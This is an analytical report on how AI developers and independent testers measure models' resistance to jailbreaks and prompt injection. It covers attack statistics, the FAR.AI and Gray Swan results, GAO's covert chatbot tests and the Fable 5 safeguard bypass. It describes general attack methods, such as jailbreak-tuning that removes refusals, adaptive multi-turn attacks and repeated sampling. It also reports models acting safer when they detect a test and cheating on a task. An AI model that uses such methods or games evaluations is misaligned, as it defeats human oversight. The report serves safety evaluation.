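Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures, because few companies disclose how capable a model would have been without a safety measure. The measure had a modest effect. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do far more than its predecessor. An attacker who can pick the tasks or try again would lose less capability than the scores suggest. Because this is a capability test, it doesn't measure Kimi's resistance to jailbreaks.

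### What open weights change

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines and change it. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Google also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

Most of a company's safeguards don't apply to a model that users download. There is no account to suspend, no staff reviewing traffic and no separate classifier unless the user installs one. Google offers ShieldGemma, a family of models for screening content, but a criminal would leave it out, and the only remaining safeguard would be the model's own training to refuse harmful requests.

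Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of jailbreak prompts, and a classifier on the company's website catches 95% of the harmful answers. About 0.5% of the attacks would succeed on the website, compared with 10% against a downloaded copy of the model without the classifier. If the company published only the 0.5% figure, it would understate the success rate against the downloaded model by a factor of twenty.

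Even the 10% would not last, because users can train the refusals away. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to give in to a jailbreak, removed R1's guardrails while preserving the quality of its answers. An attacker then doesn't need to find a clever prompt, and the original jailbreak results no longer describe the model in use.

An attacker with the weights can also run a program that tries millions of prompts without anyone noticing, whereas a hosted service may ban a user after hundreds of failed attempts. The program can use the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to a prompt bring it closer to success. If it finds a jailbreak, the company can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's new classifier against the technique that took Fable 5 off the market worked because every user of Fable 5 goes through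 Anthropic's systems.

Testing is still useful for a model with open weights, which anyone can alter, but the most useful figures are what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals, and how much money and skill it takes to remove them. Moonshot's choice to filter the training data is interesting because a user can switch off a refusal fairly cheaply, but has to teach the model anything it never learned. Moonshot's figures would be more useful if the company also tested how much fine-tuning on public hacking material it takes to get the score from 81% back to 90.5%. If a few hundred dollars' worth is enough, the filtering adds little protection.

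Closed models can also lose their guardrails if customers are allowed to fine-tune them. The same testers found that the guardrails on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were easy to remove this way. Those models are now old, but any company that sells fine-tuning should still have its red team attack the versions customers can make, as well as its own. The company does have an advantage over developers of open models, because it can run classifiers and monitoring on the fine-tuned models it hosts.

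### The developers side by side

The final table shows how fully each developer reports the six items. "Full" means a reader could understand the item without guessing, and "partial" means something important is missing. "Partial or full" means the document addresses the item, but the table doesn't distinguish between the two ratings. "Not rated" does not mean the company disclosed nothing.

Anthropic gets a full mark for its definition of success partly because of the draft severity scale it published when it brought back Fable 5. OpenAI gets only a partial mark for information about its attackers because it doesn't name the four outside firms, although it describes their access well. The models' dates matter as much as the marks, because the xAI and DeepSeek rows describe models those companies have since replaced, while the top three rows describe models from September and October 2026.

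| Developer | Document and date | Safeguards described | Attackers and access | Effort | Definition of success | Results | Failures with fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 card, September 2026, and severity scale | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon report, October 2026 | Partial or full | Not rated | Not rated | Partial or full | Partial or full | Not rated |
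| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 report, July 2026 | Partial or full | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Partial or full | Not rated |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast cards, August and September 2025 | Partial or full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial or full | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | R1 paper in Nature, September 2025 | Partial or full | Partial | Not rated | Not rated | Partial or full | Not rated |
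| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro release, October 2026, as The Next Web reported it | Partial | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral | No safety framework as of September 2026, according to Zhu | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

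## Can the published results be compared?

Published attack success rates are comparable when one tester has run the same attacks on several models under the same rules. OpenAI's refusal figures for five GPT models meet that condition. A rate in an Anthropic report usually can't be compared with one in an OpenAI report, because the companies choose different requests, attackers, numbers of attempts and definitions of success. Any of these choices can change the result severalfold.

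Jailbreak studies often make invalid comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens these to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. The term "attack success rate" is also confusing, because it usually means the share of harmful requests that got an answer, not the share of attacks that worked. If an attacker tries one request 50 times and succeeds once, the request can count as a complete success.

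### Requests, attackers and judges

Anthropic's late-2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much refusal rates depend on which requests are tested. In one test without extra safeguards, the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests. In another, with 49 malicious prompts for the coding tool Claude Code, it refused 77.8% of the time. Neither test used jailbreaks. If a company published only the first result, its model would appear to refuse all malicious coding requests.

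Some test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to represent banned political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two wouldn't. The earlier study reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so many of the successes it counted may have been answers that the policy allowed.

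The type of attack matters just as much. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models, including Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining failures came from adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo got rates for GPT-5.2 of 4.3% in a baseline test and 78.5% with attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

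Results also depend on which safeguards are active during the test. In the Claude Code test, Anthropic added standing instructions and a reminder to check whether files were malicious, and refusals rose from 77.8% to 97.35%. The failure rate fell by a factor of about eight without any change to the model.

A judge, often another AI model, then decides whether each attack succeeded. If the true success rate is a, and the judge correctly flags a share c of the successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, the measured rate is c × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's mix of missed successes and wrongly flagged failures differs between the models, it can report 60% for one and 46% for the other. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second model was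 safer.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If one request in a thousand gets a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and over nine in ten of the reported successes will be false alarms. Judges can also miss real successes. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), human experts checked FAR.AI's automated judge. In biology, the judge missed 21 of the 61 answers that the experts counted as successful jailbreaks.

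Testers also disagree about when partial help counts as a successful jailbreak. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI count any answer that gives specific, usable steps towards the attacker's goal, even if it opens with an apology, and they don't check whether the steps are correct. OpenAI's test for Astra also measures how much ability the model loses under the jailbreak. A detailed but wrong recipe could therefore count as a success in FAR.AI's test but not in OpenAI's.

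### How attempts change the rate

One study compared two ways of attacking Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the study allowed 392 answers per request for the first method and one for the second. An attack with a 1% chance of working per try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the study couldn't show which method was better.

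If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each jailbreak attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and about 87% for 200. A company could honestly report 1%, 10% or 87% for the same model, depending on how many attempts it counts.

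Repeating a request many times can even substitute for a skillful jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% with a similar number of attempts, though with a different judge.

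The formula can't reliably convert one company's single-attempt rate into another's 200-attempt rate, because the average hides how success is spread across requests. Two models can both have a 1% single-attempt rate and get very different results after 200 attempts. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the rate stays at 1% however many attempts are made. If instead every request has a 1% chance on every attempt, 87% of requests succeed at least once in 200 attempts.

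Real results fall between the extremes. The table applies the formula to Opus 4.5's single-attempt rates for prompt injection. The tool-use figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the coding figures from Anthropic. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Test | Rate at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Measured rate |
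|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Coding, standard | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |

The measured rates are lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others. The gap is especially large in coding, even though the attacker there learned from failed attempts, which should have made later ones more effective.

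It is also hard to estimate a single-attempt success rate from a multi-attempt one. OpenAI reported that prompt injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. It would be 0.6% if every case was equally hard, and 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in a few cases and never in the rest. Companies can avoid this problem by publishing success rates for several different numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5.

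### What "none found" supports

Even if no attack in a test succeeds, the model may still have a meaningful failure rate. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is close to 3/n unless n is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if none of 520 prompts succeeds, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Such a result is useful evidence about common failures but much weaker evidence about rare ones, because a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would still get a perfect score on this test 59% of the time.

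According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. This is impressive, but the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%, so the result is compatible with a successful attack in one of every 43 similar scenarios.

Opus 4.5's perfect score on computer use is much weaker evidence. With extended thinking, the model resisted every attack, even when the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The other 200-attempt results in the same table are 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, which are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the test apparently had only 14 scenarios. Zero failures in 14 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 19% on the true failure rate. The small number of scenarios also explains why an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to do worse with safeguards on (92.9%)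 than off (85.7%), since the difference is a single scenario.

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and test prompts often aren't independent. Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur shows that even a modest correlation within families of 25 prompts reduces the information in a test by about 70%. On that estimate, 520 prompts would provide as much information as about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

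An adaptive campaign is an extreme case of the same problem. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. The 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to Fable 5.1 therefore don't support an upper bound of 3 in 6,500 on the success rate. OpenAI says four outside firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met its criteria. If each firm ran one campaign, the upper bound is 53%, so a fifth firm of similar skill might still have had about an even chance of success.

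A failed expert campaign still provides as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if the testers nearly always break weak models and rarely break strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, the testers would succeed against 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is strong by nine. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that it is strong rises from 50% to 90%. If the testers would also succeed against 85% of strong models, the same failure would be only weak evidence of strength. Companies could measure their testers' ability by first giving them a model with known weaknesses, but Kaur reports that almost none publish the result.

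All these bounds apply only to attacks like those tested. A new technique isn't a random draw from the tester's list, so no number of clean results on that list puts an upper bound on how often it will work.

Comparing two models takes even more data than testing one. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% would require about 3,700 prompts per model. Many safety tests are far smaller, so a small improvement from one report to the next may well be noise.

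### Rates, jailbreak counts, hours and dollars

Some testers avoid success rates and use units closer to what an attacker cares about. The table compares the four main ones.

| Unit | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often particular attacks worked on particular requests | Changes with the requests, attempts and judge |
| Universal jailbreaks found | How many methods worked across a whole domain | Depends on the cut-off and the number of methods tried |
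| Expert hours | How long skilled people took to succeed, or worked without success | Skill, access and tools vary between teams |
| Dollars per jailbreak | What finding a working method cost with a given set of tools | Leaves out the cost of building the tools |

Counts of universal jailbreaks are the easiest results to misread. Timm and colleagues call a method universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, or 54 of 72. If the best attack on one model works 53 times and the best attack on another works 54 times, the first model has no universal jailbreaks and the second has one, although the two models are almost equally weak. The count also depends on how the attacks are chosen. In FAR.AI's testing of Grok 4.5, experts who chose the combinations of techniques found about six times as many universal jailbreaks as a random search did, from half as many candidates.

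OpenAI says it wants universal jailbreaks to take a long time to find, and expert hours come closest to measuring that. Anthropic has used the unit for years. The title of the paper that introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, cited in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". But a thousand hours from beginners may reveal less than fifty from a specialist who can see which safeguard blocked each request. A total also doesn't show how the time was divided. Ten people working separately for ten hours each may all find the same easy weaknesses, while one person with a hundred hours can follow up a promising lead.

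Dollar figures are easier to understand and let readers compare models, provided one tester produced them all. FAR.AI's estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting a real criminal's costs. When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreak, it publishes a minimum cost. That minimum rises as testers try more methods without success, by the logic of the 3/n rule. So a figure of "more than $10,000" for one model and "more than $20,000" for another might only mean that the testers tried twice as many attacks on the second.

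The most useful measure depends on the attacker. A scammer who sends one crude prompt to each of many AI services cares about the success rate of a single attempt, while a group that plans to spend months on one model cares about how many hours and how much money a jailbreak takes.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

These differences can mislead even a careful reader. In late 2025, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's on GPT-5 and noted that their approaches differed. Anthropic published success rates for attackers with up to 200 attempts, while VentureBeat describes OpenAI's approach as single-attempt figures combined with repeated patching.

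VentureBeat's table gives single-attempt success rates in coding of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5. The two figures are hardly comparable. The 4.7% comes from Gray Swan's benchmark for agents that use tools, which The Decoder describes as a test of prompt injection. Anthropic's actual single-attempt figures for coding were 0.3% and 0.7%. The 89% comes from outside firms that tested GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it, and VentureBeat reports that the rate fell below 1% within two weeks. A buyer who relied on that row might conclude that GPT-5 was 19 times easier to attack than Opus 4.5.

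Prompt injections and jailbreaks also need separate comparisons, because a prompt injection comes from an outsider and a jailbreak comes from the user. One chart in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5 combines the two, so readers can't work out the jailbreak rate from it.

The contrast is now out of date because both companies have begun to publish multi-attempt results. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. This comparison is close to fair if Gray Swan used the same attacks and level of safeguards for both models. The companies' reports contain no jailbreak results that are as comparable.

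### Models that recognise a test

Even identical tests can give misleading results if models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' reasoning about testing had increased during the training of o3 and newer models, and that this awareness had already influenced the results of some safety evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, found that models recognised traditional safety tests more often than they mistook real use for a test. Simulated conversations that resembled real use largely removed this difference.

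Models may behave well only when they are being tested, and there is some evidence for this. Bharadwaj summarises research by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they may be in a test, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

OpenAI's latest study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a different pattern. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in models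 that often guessed the purpose wrongly.

This may help explain a result from another small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and roughly what it measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to learning what was being measured. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task in detail.

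The share of samples in which a model mentions being tested doesn't always rise with newer models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that it was 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it, so a falling share is only weakly reassuring.

Most of this research concerns how models behave on their own, not how they respond to jailbreaks. A model that detects a red-team exercise might refuse more firmly than usual, or it might treat the request as harmless practice and answer it. The effect should be smaller for separate classifiers, which screen the content whether or not the main model detects the test. The risk is greatest when models are compared without such classifiers, because one may score better simply by detecting the test and behaving as the testers wanted.

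## Do the claims hold up when outsiders test released models?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims mostly hold up when outsiders try known jailbreaks without adapting them to the model. The same jailbreaks broke Google's and xAI's mid-2026 models at an estimated cost of under $300 each. But government investigators who improvised got plans for violent attacks from all four companies' chatbots, in under 12 hours each.

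### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran the fairest comparison so far by attacking four companies' models with the same jailbreaks in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources, which combine into over 100 million candidates. They drew 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team first tried every candidate on a few harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Candidates that did well went on to a full set of 72 requests per domain, and the team called a candidate universal if its success rate reached 75%.

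| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search | What the developer had published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | In 2025, a promise to deploy only models that answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | Safety results given only as changes from an earlier model |
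| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | A statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak as of 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | A description of its safeguards as OpenAI's "most robust yet" |

The expert-guided results are more alarming. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the candidates the red-teamer chose were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the candidates to either model. An attacker with similar experience and tools would barely need to search, so the cost estimates, which assume random search, are probably too high for skilled attackers.

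The public learned far more about Gemini 3.1 Pro from these results than from Google's own card. In 2025, xAI set a limit for Grok of 1 answer in 20 requests, whereas a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test gets answers to at least 15 in 20. xAI set that limit for its own test queries and may since have dropped it, but the gap is still very large.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence for OpenAI's layered approach. In OpenAI's own test without the outer safeguards, the model refused only 5.8% of known jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology. FAR.AI attacked the product through OpenAI's public API and found no universal jailbreak. The two tests used different attacks, but the outer safeguards probably stopped many requests that the model would have answered.

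Differences in the test settings don't explain the gap between the companies. FAR.AI first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the other two models at high reasoning. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the settings put the two models that did best at a disadvantage.

### What FAR.AI's test could have missed

FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5, but errors by the automated judge weaken this evidence. A human check found that the judge had missed about a third of the successful biology answers. If it missed that share for a particular jailbreak, a method that worked every time would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Reaching 75% was possible, since FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, but some effective methods may have fallen just short.

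The judge's misses are less of a concern for Claude and GPT. FAR.AI's staff read 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review of the cases where they disagreed with the judge.

A bigger limitation is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which are often the best way to break strong safeguards but would have cost too much to run at this scale. AISI's experts found a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, while FAR.AI found none on the same model. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between the two tests, or AISI's experts may have succeeded because they could adapt their attacks. FAR.AI also tested only chats, so its results don't show how the safeguards perform when a model works as an agent.

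The dollar figures are much less reliable than the ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity at $24, while the technical report estimates $206 for a universal cyber jailbreak. The report's median cost of breaking Grok across the five domains ranges from $120 to $925, depending on how the attacker screens candidates. The ranking stays the same throughout, with Grok the cheapest to break, Gemini next, and Claude and GPT well above both.

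### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also proposed a pass mark for jailbreaks, which the companies' own frameworks mostly lack. A model meets its Minimal Standard for Safeguards if no jailbreak that attackers could easily find, built from the known techniques in FAR.AI's collection, reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fail, since FAR.AI found many such jailbreaks by random search.

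The case for this standard is strong because it requires only defences that other developers already use and have described publicly. A company that fails it therefore can't reasonably argue that the problem is unsolved. FAR.AI also plans to revise the standard as attacks improve, which partly answers the objection that any fixed pass mark soon goes out of date.

Passing the standard means much less than failing it, because it excludes adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a secure model. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services. That would be sensible as long as buyers don't treat a pass as proof of safety.

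### The government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried the kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. Its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a car bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

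All four chatbots gave information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, including a method and specific locations. Each chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

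*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes investigators who posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from government and academic sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-ups to the answers they got. They had planned to give up after 24 working hours but succeeded in less than half that time. A tester who used only the prewritten prompts would have reported a perfect result for every company.

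Brinsa reports that OpenAI later reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found three that fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of under 1%. Yet the conversation ended with a viable attack plan. OpenAI and GAO can both be right, because a user can build a plan from answers that each look acceptable. A company that publishes only the share of bad answers would miss this kind of failure.

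The companies' monitoring caught some of the activity, but only after a real attacker would already have had the plan. One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

GAO's report can't show which chatbot is safest, because it identifies the platforms only as A to D and GAO tested each one with only one scenario. Four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The results are strong evidence that a determined amateur could get this kind of help in spring 2026, but they give little indication of how often one would succeed.

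The test results also don't contradict what Anthropic and OpenAI claim about their strongest safeguards, which mainly target chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, not car bombs or rifles. The tests took place before the release of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models. But someone who read only the companies' safety frameworks could easily overlook how much help with ordinary violence a chatbot might give.

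### What Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one would get through. Anthropic said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

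Outsiders had trouble testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from the start. On 10 June, Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage" over hidden limits on what the model could do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations also couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened every time.

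Rerouting blocked requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is a reasonable safeguard, but it can mislead testers. A tester who gets a weak answer may conclude that Fable 5 lacks a skill when the answer came from Opus 4.8. Testers also need to know which model gave a harmful answer before they report a jailbreak. Anthropic says it now tells users when it reroutes a request, which should help with both problems.

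### The June order and Anthropic's defence

The US government acted three days after launch, after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

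Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. When it repeated the tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic describes the behaviour as routine defensive work that its classifiers would normally have blocked only as a precaution.

This is a good argument about severity, because the jailbreak added little danger if an attacker could get the same result from a cheaper model. But it doesn't show what the technique could have done on harder targets, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter most. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the special cyber capabilities of Mythos, but it didn't publish how many vulnerabilities or test runs it based that conclusion on.

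The government hasn't publicly explained why a bypass with these results justified withdrawing two models worldwide, and Anthropic hasn't released the full evidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials overreacted or the company understated the problem.

### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

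Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a reworded version or a different attack. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it made. By the 3/n rule, it would need at least 300 or so to support the 99% figure.

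The only outside support for the claim comes through Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had taken Fable 5 off the market over a bypass of the old safeguards. Both judgments may be right, since a strong system can still have a serious weakness, but a published test report from CAISI would be much more useful than Anthropic's account of its opinion.

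Anthropic concedes that the fix, a new classifier, blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from identifying harmful requests better and how much from blocking more requests of every kind.

FAR.AI's test in the week of 13 July therefore covers the strengthened version of Fable 5, not the one that launched in June. Its biology result soon went out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote its rules to allow more harmless uses. The change is good for scientists, but someone would have to repeat FAR.AI's biology test to know whether the new classifier is as hard to get past as the old one.

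In November, after Anthropic published its draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed its own. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the Forum's scale to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum's scale grades a jailbreak on the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to use, which are close to Anthropic's criteria.

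### Gray Swan's figures for the newest models

Most of these tests cover models that companies have since replaced. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is more current. The security firm, which attacked Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, runs its own benchmarks on new releases and publishes the results. It keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. The table shows the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon.

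| Model | Date on the tracker | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On these figures, an attempt is about four times as likely to work on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, and about twice as likely in biology. This comparison is much better than one between Google's and OpenAI's own documents, because Gray Swan uses the same benchmark for both models. But more than one in a hundred attempts succeed against even the best model here, and a real attacker can try again.

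Gray Swan's results roughly match OpenAI's. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra without the outer safeguards failed to refuse about 2% to 3% of known jailbreak prompts in biology. Gray Swan's figure for the upgraded model is 2.9%. The two tests used different prompts and model versions, so the match may be partly coincidence, but Gray Swan's result gives no sign that OpenAI's figures were misleading.

For some models, the tracker may be the main source of safety results. It has a report on Gemini 4 Carbon, which was still missing from Google's list of model cards 13 days after the model's release.

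Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models. In the one held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If participants had spread their attempts evenly over the 26 models, about 660 attacks on Terra would have succeeded.

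Skill made a big difference. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. A company that hired a few red-teamers from among those who broke none could easily report that nobody had found a jailbreak.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2 December 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on the tracker. The article covers how models behave as autonomous agents, so its findings may not apply to jailbreaks in ordinary chats.

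### Other rankings

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety ranking on 1 December. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an index that combines four public tests with a new one, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. The index focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and child abuse.

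A model scores higher on the index for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, though refusals count for more. That makes it useful for judging changes like Anthropic's new cyber classifier, which blocked more harmful requests and more harmless ones. But one combined score can hide a serious weakness. A model could make up for some failures on dangerous requests by handling harmless ones very well, and only one of the five component tests is Artificial Analysis's new test of jailbreak techniques.

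Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models itself without separate safety classifiers. This is the right comparison for a government worried about criminals, who would leave the classifiers out. It is less useful to a business buying an open model from a hosting company, which may add its own protections.

F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, publishes a monthly security score called CASI, on which higher is better. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. In the newer ranking on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31. If that reflects a real improvement, FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 are a poor guide to xAI's current model.

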